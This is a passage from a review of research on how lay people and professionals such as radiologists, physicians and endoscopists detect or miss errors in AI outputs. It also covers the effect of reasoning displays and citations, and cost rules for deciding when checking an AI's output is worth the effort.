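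Wording also affected whether human readers flagged errors. The researchers rewrote passages in either a hedged tone, with words such as "might" and "seems", or a confident one, with phrases such as "without doubt". Among participants, 50.4% flagged an error in the hedged passages, 47.0% in the original passages and 40.5% in the confident ones. Trust ratings differed little, at 2.56 for the hedged passages and 2.70 for the other two versions.

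Every participant in that experiment saw reasoning, so we can't tell whether people would have judged the verdicts better without it. The layout was also always the same, whereas Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) varied it in their study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's work on arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats. All the original answers were correct, and the researchers planted a single error in some of the reasoning. Participants had to say which step contained an error, if any did.

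| Format | Chosen as favourite | Clean reasoning wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

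Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions into smaller problems but verify better with plain text. Participants located 95.5% of errors with plain text and 57.1% with plans. The preference is much weaker than the abstract suggests, since 13 people chose plans as their favourite, 11 chose decompositions and 11 chose plain text. When participants were asked separately which format made errors easiest to detect, plain text came first with 16 votes.

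When the reasoning broke a problem into smaller ones, people could still locate errors, but they more often saw errors that weren't there. A false alarm wastes a professional's time and may lead to a change for the worse. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, and only some of those 50 judgments concerned clean reasoning. The difference between false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% therefore probably comes down to about three people. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because only two of the formats had planted errors in the factual questions. Plain text seems a sensible default, but one classroom study can't establish much more than that.

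Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, and participants often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats. A busy checker would want to examine the decisive step first, but none of the formats made that step obvious.

### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

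The people in these experiments had little information that the model lacked. Professionals often have a lot of it, such as what the client said on the phone or what the site looked like after rain. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment designed around this difference.

Researchers asked 752 online workers to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged candidates who had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For each candidate, they made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and made a final decision. After 20 candidates, they also saw a third score for personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting a candidate. The formula for the correct decision gave this score more weight than either of the others. The AI never had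 this score, and the researchers told participants so.

A third of the participants saw only the recommendation, after an animation indicating that the AI was thinking. The rest also saw a short or longer passage of reasoning. When participants and the AI had the same information, participants agreed with the AI in 88.7% of final decisions without reasoning, 90.0% with the short passage and 90.7% with the longer one. Once participants had the extra score, agreement was 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with the short passage and 81.7% with the longer one.

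The extra score made all three groups more accurate, by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the short passage and 15.0 for those who saw the longer one. Reading the AI's reasons led people to make less use of information that only they had. The effect was modest, about four decisions in 100 when measured by agreement. It appeared even though participants had first committed to their own answer and knew what the AI was missing, either of which might have been expected to prevent it.

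The smaller improvement among people who saw the AI's reasoning may partly reflect a better start. Improvement was measured as the difference between the first 20 candidates and the next 20, and Chen and colleagues note that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate while they had the same information as the AI.

Participants also did not read a raw trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own reasoning was too long, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. For the longer passage, they asked for three reasons supporting the decision, written in the first person as if the writer were still working it out. This probably removed any doubts in the original. The rewritten text was close to the supporting explanation in Palod and colleagues' study, the display that led people to accept the most wrong answers. The two results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest, but neither shows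 that raw traces have the same effect.

A much smaller study appears to point the other way. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can estimate how far one member of a network trusts another from a map of the other members' trust ratings. The researchers also gave 12 such questions to 20 volunteers who had basic maths but no background in the subject. Each question appeared twice, once with a model's explanation and once without. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%.

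Wang and colleagues hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, so participants had to work out their own. The condition without an explanation apparently offered no AI help, so the study compares novices working alone with novices given a worked solution without its final answer. Participants did better with the worked solution, but this doesn't show that they would catch a mistake in it. The three models scored about 0.67 out of 1 on the full set of questions from which the researchers drew the study's 12, so following them was probably a good strategy for a beginner.

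These results are compatible because seeing reasons generally makes people more willing to accept what the AI proposes. This helps when the AI is right more often than the reader would be alone, as it probably was for Wang and colleagues' volunteers. It does harm when the reader has good grounds to overrule the AI. The hiring experiment showed both effects in the same people, who gained a little from the reasoning at first but, once they had an advantage over the AI, made less use of it because of the reasoning.

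Palod and colleagues' figures for supporting explanations show how overall accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose the same acceptance rates applied to a tool that is right 80 times in 100. With the answer alone, people would accept about 49 of the 80 right answers and reject 9 of the 20 wrong ones, for 58 correct judgments. With a supporting explanation, they would accept 60 right answers and reject 8 wrong ones, for 68 correct judgments. But they would also accept 12 wrong answers instead of 11. If the tool were right only 20 times in 100, the explanation would reduce correct judgments from about 50 to 48.

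Nobody has tested whether the rates would stay the same with a better or worse tool, and people would presumably notice one that was nearly always wrong. The example shows that reasons can reduce under-reliance without reducing over-reliance. That is useful because people no longer redo good work they would have rejected. But a professional who signs a drawing is liable for the errors that get through. There is little evidence that displayed reasoning reduces those errors, and it rests mainly on a few judgments in favour of arguments on both sides.

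It is hard to say how far these results apply to professionals. Professionals have private knowledge, as the hiring managers did in the second half of the experiment. But the hiring managers' knowledge was a score on the screen, and the researchers had trained them to use it. An architect's sense that a site floods is easier to forget while reading three confident paragraphs about drainage. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might resist the AI more because they are sure of their own knowledge, or less if the reasoning uses authoritative jargon from their field. Between 58% and 66% of participants in each group reported some hiring experience, but their task was to judge invented candidates by a hidden formula, which differs from a recruiter's work.

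Professionals can also verify an answer. Palod and colleagues intended their participants to be unable to do this, so the participants had nearly nothing but the explanation to go on. An architect can look up any clause that a trace cites, but has to make the effort. Trials with doctors give a better idea of whether trained people catch the errors.

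## Do trained professionals catch AI errors?

Doctors miss many of the errors in AI advice, even in their own specialty. In most trials that gave qualified people wrong advice, they became less accurate. Experience reduced this effect but did not reliably prevent it. Medicine has the most trials of this kind, partly because researchers can reuse old cases with a confirmed diagnosis and score every answer.

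### What wrong advice does to accuracy

The largest effects appeared in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was produced by an AI system, but there was no such system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

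| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did better than their juniors but still misjudged more than half of the 12 images that came with a wrong suggestion. Every image had a suggestion, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice and can't show how the radiologists would have done alone. They might have misjudged some of those 12 images anyway.

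Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured clinicians' accuracy both with and without AI. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each participant then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The standard predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3.

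Neither experiment used a language model, but Qazi and colleagues used one in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the others got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

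Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations altered to include errors scored 73.3%. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's 76.1%. These averages seem to include the three cases whose recommendations were left unaltered for both groups. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 62% on the other cases by either measure. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

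The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not prevent the problem, but it doesn't show that the training had no effect, because untrained physicians might have done even worse. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

The planted error rates were 30% in the mammography experiment and 50% in the other two. No hospital would keep a tool that was wrong so often, and mistakes in the experiments couldn't harm patients. It isn't clear which way these differences from real practice skew the results. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test of AI medical advice, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. People might therefore be less likely to catch each error a more accurate tool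 makes.

Results from real breast screening are more encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity). The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, not how often the radiologists caught the tool's mistakes. Still, it shows that AI support can improve overall results even if radiologists are vulnerable to planted errors.

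### Does experience protect the checker?

An experienced professional can often work out the answer independently and notice when the AI's answer is different. This was clearest in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), in which nine radiologists checked brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery). They read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without it. In half of the scans, the tool had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

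The three least experienced readers had a year or less in neuroradiology. They confidently dismissed these harmless features in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see its marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the three very experienced readers.

The tool also raised the share of real aneurysms that the novices found from 69% to 100%. But they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false alarms, up from 9.

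Unlike the experts in Kim and colleagues' study, the very experienced mammogram readers were swayed by AI errors. Kim and colleagues had only three readers at each level, so they may have happened to recruit three careful experts. The difference between the tasks may also matter. A radiologist can follow a marked artery through the scan and see that the bulge is just a loop, much as the lung radiologists could check the circled spots. A BI-RADS rating is a judgment on a scale, and the image may contain little that settles whether the rating should be one step higher. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate, which fits this explanation.

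Less experienced people also stand to gain the most from good advice. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five cases each of rare blood diseases. Suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 significantly improved the diagnoses of the less experienced physicians but not those of the specialists. When the model's list of ten possible diagnoses did not include the right one, the physicians' accuracy often stayed the same or fell. An office that gives AI tools to its junior staff would face the same trade-off, since junior staff get the most help and are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

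There is less reason to think that familiarity with AI tools protects professionals from AI errors. In a mammography pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists with a lot of experience of such tools made about as many errors as those with little. Trying to shape the radiologists' attitude to AI beforehand made no significant difference. Experience with mammography made no significant difference either, contrary to Dratsch and colleagues' result, but a pilot study could easily miss a real effect.

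Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent whichever source was named, so some of this vulnerability is not specific to AI. Language models might still be more misleading than older tools because their prose sounds confident. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap", but Sánchez found no study that had tested it directly.

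Time pressure could also undermine expertise, since working out an independent answer takes time. These trials didn't vary how long people had, so we can't tell from them how much it matters. Kim and colleagues' readers finished each scan about a quarter faster with AI. The very experienced readers also sped up, with no clear loss of accuracy, so faster reading isn't always careless.

### When the AI misses something

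Most of the errors above were wrong suggestions, which at least give the professional something to question. A tool can also fail to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

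The readers seem to have assumed that if the AI marked nothing, there was nothing to find. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Comments from the aneurysm readers suggest how this could happen, since many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch as much as possible and worried little about what it might miss. Lay readers had similar trouble noticing missing steps in a model's reasoning.

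Professionals are much better at catching errors when they know the material first-hand. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who checks such a note was usually in the room and can compare it with what the patient said. Even so, the review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

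### Do explanations or citations help professionals?

Half of Jabbour and colleagues' participants also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the model. Some heatmaps from the biased models highlighted clearly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An attentive clinician could have noticed this and discounted the prediction. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without them.

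Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations did not mitigate the harm is slightly too strong. The difference was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the data are compatible with a useful benefit as well as with none. Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, says the problem is that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. Someone viewing a heatmap must recognise the highlighted area and work out why it shouldn't matter.

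Written reasoning is easier to follow. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested it on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI, and three groups each saw GPT-4's output in a different format. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the output and added none of their own.

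| Format | Cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong | Gain over no AI, in points | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% | 5.0 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 35% | 2.5 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The last column gives a range when some wrong diagnoses came with a correct explanation and others with an incorrect one. Radiologists followed more of the wrong diagnoses when the explanation was also wrong.

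Step-by-step reasoning clearly gave the best overall accuracy, but the last column doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' claim that it helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors". Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or none. They were presumably more accurate because they accepted more of the correct diagnoses, as lay participants did when they saw reasoning. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps. The radiologists' advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but disappeared when they included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

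The ranked list of five possible diagnoses did surprisingly badly. Radiologists followed its first suggestion most of the time, even when it was wrong. Doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and the list might have been expected to encourage this. GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, so harder cases may explain some of the gap between formats. The researchers also counted any match with GPT-4's wrong diagnosis as following it, including cases where the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone.

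Citations let professionals check an AI's response against outside sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries used them. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response of an AI tool, CORA, and the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's response, then gave a final answer.

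The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, they had been right and CORA was wrong, and these cases test whether they can resist an AI error.

When they had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The same judgment helped them when they had been wrong and CORA was right. They switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases where they thought a source supported it, and in 34.0% of cases where they thought none did.

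This result is much better than the one for heatmaps, because the physicians used the sources to tell good answers from bad ones. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three saw a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Relying on apparent support was therefore sensible, but it failed when a source seemed to back a wrong answer. In those cases, physicians gave up a right answer about two times in three.

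However, the sources may not have caused the physicians to change their minds. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and a physician who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer might have judged its sources more favorably. The numbers are also small, so the figure of 8 in 23 would change noticeably if two or three decisions had gone the other way.

### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

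Many people instinctively think professionals should decide before looking at the AI's answer. A doctor who sees that answer first may anchor on it, treating it as a starting point and adjusting too little. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks before the original scan, and the novices were badly misled. But every reader with AI followed that order, so we can't tell from this study whether looking at the scan first would have protected the novices.

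In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered before seeing CORA's answer, yet they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA wrongly contradicted. Answering first evidently doesn't fully protect against AI errors. It may still have helped, but the study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first.

A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared having AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. According to a summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, physicians did better in both cases than with conventional resources. However, overall improvement can hide a difference between the two orders in how well people resist wrong advice.

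AI output can also change professionals' confidence without changing their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was greater trust in the AI. These residents may feel surer of a diagnosis without having looked at the image again.

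Deciding first can also lead to errors, because people can anchor on their own mistakes. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Sánchez reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have stuck with their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. They also suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

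Chanda and colleagues' figures show that the same physicians both under-relied and over-relied on CORA. When CORA was right and the physicians had been wrong, they didn't switch to its answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they gave up their correct answer in 35% of cases. In total, they lost more correct answers through under-reliance than over-reliance, because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong.

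### Does regular AI use weaken the skill to check?

Working out an independent answer protects professionals only while they can still do it. If they let the AI do the work for months, they may lose that ability. Sánchez searched four medical databases and found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopies.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland began using AI that flags possible adenomas during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

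A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but factors other than the endoscopists' skill could have changed. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. If the endoscopists tended to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Seasonal differences or an existing trend could also have contributed. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for factors they had recorded.

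Even if AI use caused the drop, three months in one country can't show whether it lasts, or whether the endoscopists had lost skill or were just less attentive when the AI was off. The mammogram readers missed more cancers as soon as they had AI prompts, so attention can slip without any loss of skill. Endoscopists who have lost skill need practice without AI, but those who have stopped looking carefully may only need a reason to pay attention.

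Patients may still be better off with the AI. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. The concern is mostly about how well endoscopists find adenomas when they work without the tool or when the tool misses one. Budzyń and colleagues measured only examinations without the tool.

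The software architects who worried about "cognitive debt" feared a similar loss but had no measurements. Endoscopy centres can track how often their staff find adenomas because detection rates are a standard measure of quality. An architecture practice doesn't usually record how many code violations its staff find without AI, so it would have trouble noticing a decline.

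## When is checking an AI output worth the effort?

A professional who thoroughly checked every AI output might save no time by using AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that some over-reliance may be a choice about where people put their effort. In their account, people weigh the effort and benefits of working through a task against those of accepting the AI's answer, often without realising it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

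The effort of checking could explain why explanations achieved so little in earlier experiments. In one, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so anyone who didn't want to read the passage had little reason to read the explanation.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online workers in the United States. They used mazes because they could vary the difficulty without requiring any special knowledge. Each maze had four possible exits, only one correct, and a simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

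The highlighting reduced over-reliance in 50-by-50 mazes but made no clear difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. A small maze takes little more effort to solve than to check, while in a large one, following a highlighted line is far quicker than finding the way out unaided.

The researchers also made the explanation harder or easier to use. When they replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied as much as with no explanation, even though the directions described the same route. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

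Mazes suit this theory unusually well because a route either crosses a wall or it doesn't, and the explanation exposed every mistake. A language model can write a tidy justification for a wrong answer that contains no such visible error. The experiments show that people respond to the effort of checking when a reliable check exists, but they don't show how often professionals have one.

### Why most explanations don't make checking easier

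Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely offer such a check. They compiled 29 results from earlier studies on whether a person working with an AI did better than either would alone. In 24 cases, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. The pair did no better in 21 of these, and in the other three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's confidence instead of an explanation. In the remaining five cases, which include the maze study, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair did better in all five. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

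Two of their examples use highlighted text to explain an AI system's answer. In one, the system says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted source, so the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In the other, it says a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reader has to read the whole review to discover that the answer is wrong.

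Some explanations let a reader confirm an AI's answer but not refute it. If an AI says a maze can be solved and shows a valid route, the route proves the answer, but a route that passes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is closest, even a valid route to one exit isn't enough, because the reader needs the shortest route to each. An architect would have the same difficulty with a model that recommends the cheapest of three cladding systems but gives a price only for that one.

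Later studies mostly fit this argument. Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't verify the exam answers, and reasoning traces barely changed how many wrong answers they accepted. Citations can make checking easier, but the check may still be unreliable. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology physicians had sources to consult and used them fairly well, but a source that seemed to support a wrong answer often misled them.

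In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate overall, but no better at resisting its wrong diagnoses. This is consistent with Fok and Weld, who accept that explanations can improve results by persuading people to trust an AI that is usually right.

### Two simple rules

Ordinary expected-value arithmetic gives a rule for deciding whether to check. A check pays when

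*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

- *p* is the probability that the output is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one.
- *L* is the loss avoided by finding the error now instead of later.
- *C* is the cost of the check, in the same units as *L*.

Suppose one output in five is wrong, and a 20-minute check finds 60% of errors. The check is worth the effort if finding an error saves more than 20 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6), or about 167 minutes. If only one output in 50 were wrong, finding an error would have to save about 28 hours. Routine work is therefore less worth checking when the tool is more accurate, but finding a mistake in a foundation design could easily save more than 28 hours.

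The rule simplifies real checking. People who rarely see errors may stop looking carefully, so *d* can fall when *p* falls. Checking also produces false alarms, and *C* should include the time spent on them.

Fok and Weld would judge reliance by a similar calculation. They call it appropriate to accept an AI's answer if the AI was more likely than the person to be right, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. The definition in the earlier worked example depends instead on whether the output was correct. That works for counting errors afterwards, but someone deciding whether to check doesn't yet know whether the output is correct.

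A second rule covers whether to use AI for the task at all. It saves time when

*P* + *C* + *p* × *R* < *H*

Here *P* is the time spent prompting, *R* is the time to repair a wrong output, and *H* is the time the task takes by hand. *C* and *p* mean the same as before, with *C* in minutes.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Prompting takes 5 minutes, repairing a wrong output takes 40, and one output in five is wrong. Checking takes 20 minutes if the AI gives its sources and 50 if the professional has to find them.

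| Average minutes per task | Sources given | No sources given |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 20 | 50 |
| Repair (0.2 × 40) | 8 | 8 |
| Total with AI | 33 | 63 |
| By hand | 60 | 60 |

The AI's output is equally accurate in both columns, but using it saves 27 minutes in one and wastes 3 in the other. It saves time only if checking takes less than 47 minutes. The industrial automation engineer's team lost time because double-checking the diagrams took longer than drawing them would have.

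These totals assume that the check finds every error. Of every 100 outputs, 20 are wrong. If the check finds only 60% of those, the professional catches 12 and accepts the other 8. The average repair time per output also falls, from 8 minutes to 4.8, because the professional repairs only the errors they catch. With sources given, a poor check therefore looks faster than a perfect one, with a total of 29.8 minutes instead of 33.

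If each missed error eventually takes more than about 378 minutes (a little over six hours) to fix, the apparent time saving disappears. A fair comparison would also include mistakes in work done by hand, but few offices know how many they make.

Employers may not know how long checking takes. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 36 graduate student workers at an American university. It describes managing a language model's flaws, including checking its output, as "invisible labor" that usage logs and adoption figures don't capture. An employer that records how much its staff use AI could mistake heavy use for time saved.

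One person's check can also serve many users. In *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), a named tutor in a first-year economics course checked AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides before 85 students received them. The AI tool worked only from the course documents, so the tutor could compare its output with a known set of sources. The share of exam marks below an important grade boundary was 24.7 percentage points lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. No group received unchecked AI materials, so the study can't show how much the checking contributed.

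An office could have one person check a summary of fire regulations that 20 people will use. This would take about a twentieth of the effort of everyone checking it separately, but any error the checker missed would reach all 20.

### Which outputs are cheapest to check?

Fok and Weld borrow a scale from research on how groups make decisions. It runs from tasks with an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, such as a maths problem, to matters of judgement or taste. Common professional outputs fall roughly in this order, from easiest to hardest to check.

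| Output | How to check it | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Redo it from the same inputs | Whether the inputs and method suit the case |
| Citation | Find the source and read the passage | Whether other sources disagree |
| Summary of a long document | Compare each statement with the document, then read the document for omissions | Whether an omission matters to this reader |
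| Prediction | Examine the data and the tool's past accuracy | Whether this prediction will come true |
| Design judgement | Verify dimensions and rules, then consider the people and the site | Which of several acceptable designs is best |

The order isn't strict. An engineer may need days to check a structural simulation with thousands of inputs, but only minutes to check a summary of a two-page letter.

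Predictions are hard to check even once the outcome is known. A forecast that gives a project an 80% chance of finishing on time may be sound even if the project finishes late. The outcome depends on things that neither the AI nor the professional could observe, and no explanation can remove that uncertainty. Professionals can judge the tool better from a long record of forecasts and results than from any single result.

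Most design proposals mix several of these types. Separating them lets an architect finish the quick checks, such as the slope of an entrance ramp, and spend the remaining time judging whether visitors will find the entrance welcoming.

### Omissions and changes across drafts

The effort of checking what a summary says depends mostly on the summary's length, but the effort of finding what it leaves out depends on the length of the original. A lawyer with a summary of a long contract might have to read the whole contract to find what is missing. Omissions are also easy to overlook, and lay readers flagged them much less often than contradictions.

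An AI draft can lose qualifications and assumptions each time it is rewritten. A 2026 commentary on the legal and business site Mondaq describes a technical note that a firm drafts with AI, summarises for internal review, rewrites for the client and condenses into a board paper. By the end, a tax conclusion that held only under certain assumptions may look unconditional. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before may find every change reasonable, so the reviewer has to compare the board paper with the original note to see what is missing.

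The Mondaq commentary supports its warning by citing Microsoft researchers who called language models "unreliable delegates", but it doesn't name their paper. The phrase comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026), which tested 19 models on editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Each task had an instruction and its reverse. In one, the model split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without paying experts to mark the work. They ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with nobody correcting the document along the way.

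| Model | Similarity to original after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

These were the three best models, and all 19 models lost about half the content on average. Losses were greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. Python code was the only field where most models preserved the document almost perfectly.

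Round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while others left the document nearly intact, so someone who checked the first few edits and found them clean could easily conclude that the tool was safe. The best models tended to corrupt content, while weaker models mostly deleted it. An accountant who only counted the entries in a ledger produced by one of the best models might therefore find them all present and miss that some were wrong.

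The Mondaq commentary's concern is small changes that accumulate unnoticed, whereas Laban and colleagues found that a few large failures caused most of the damage. They also tested reversible edits, while a summary is supposed to leave things out. Their results are a good reason to compare a final document with the original, but they don't show how often AI redrafting removes a caveat from legal advice.

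A real user would probably notice some of the failures and correct them before the next edit. Newer models may also do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on this test in 16 months.

### What people choose to check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar tools. They were general users, including many students. Of the 187 who used such tools, 51% said they verified the output selectively, 38% said they always did, and 11% said they never did.

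Participants said they were more likely to check when a mistake would have serious consequences. One said they also checked when they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge or when it seemed illogical. The software architects who adjusted their scrutiny to the possible damage described a similar approach. People seem to estimate the first rule's *L* from the stakes and its *p* from how plausible the answer looks.

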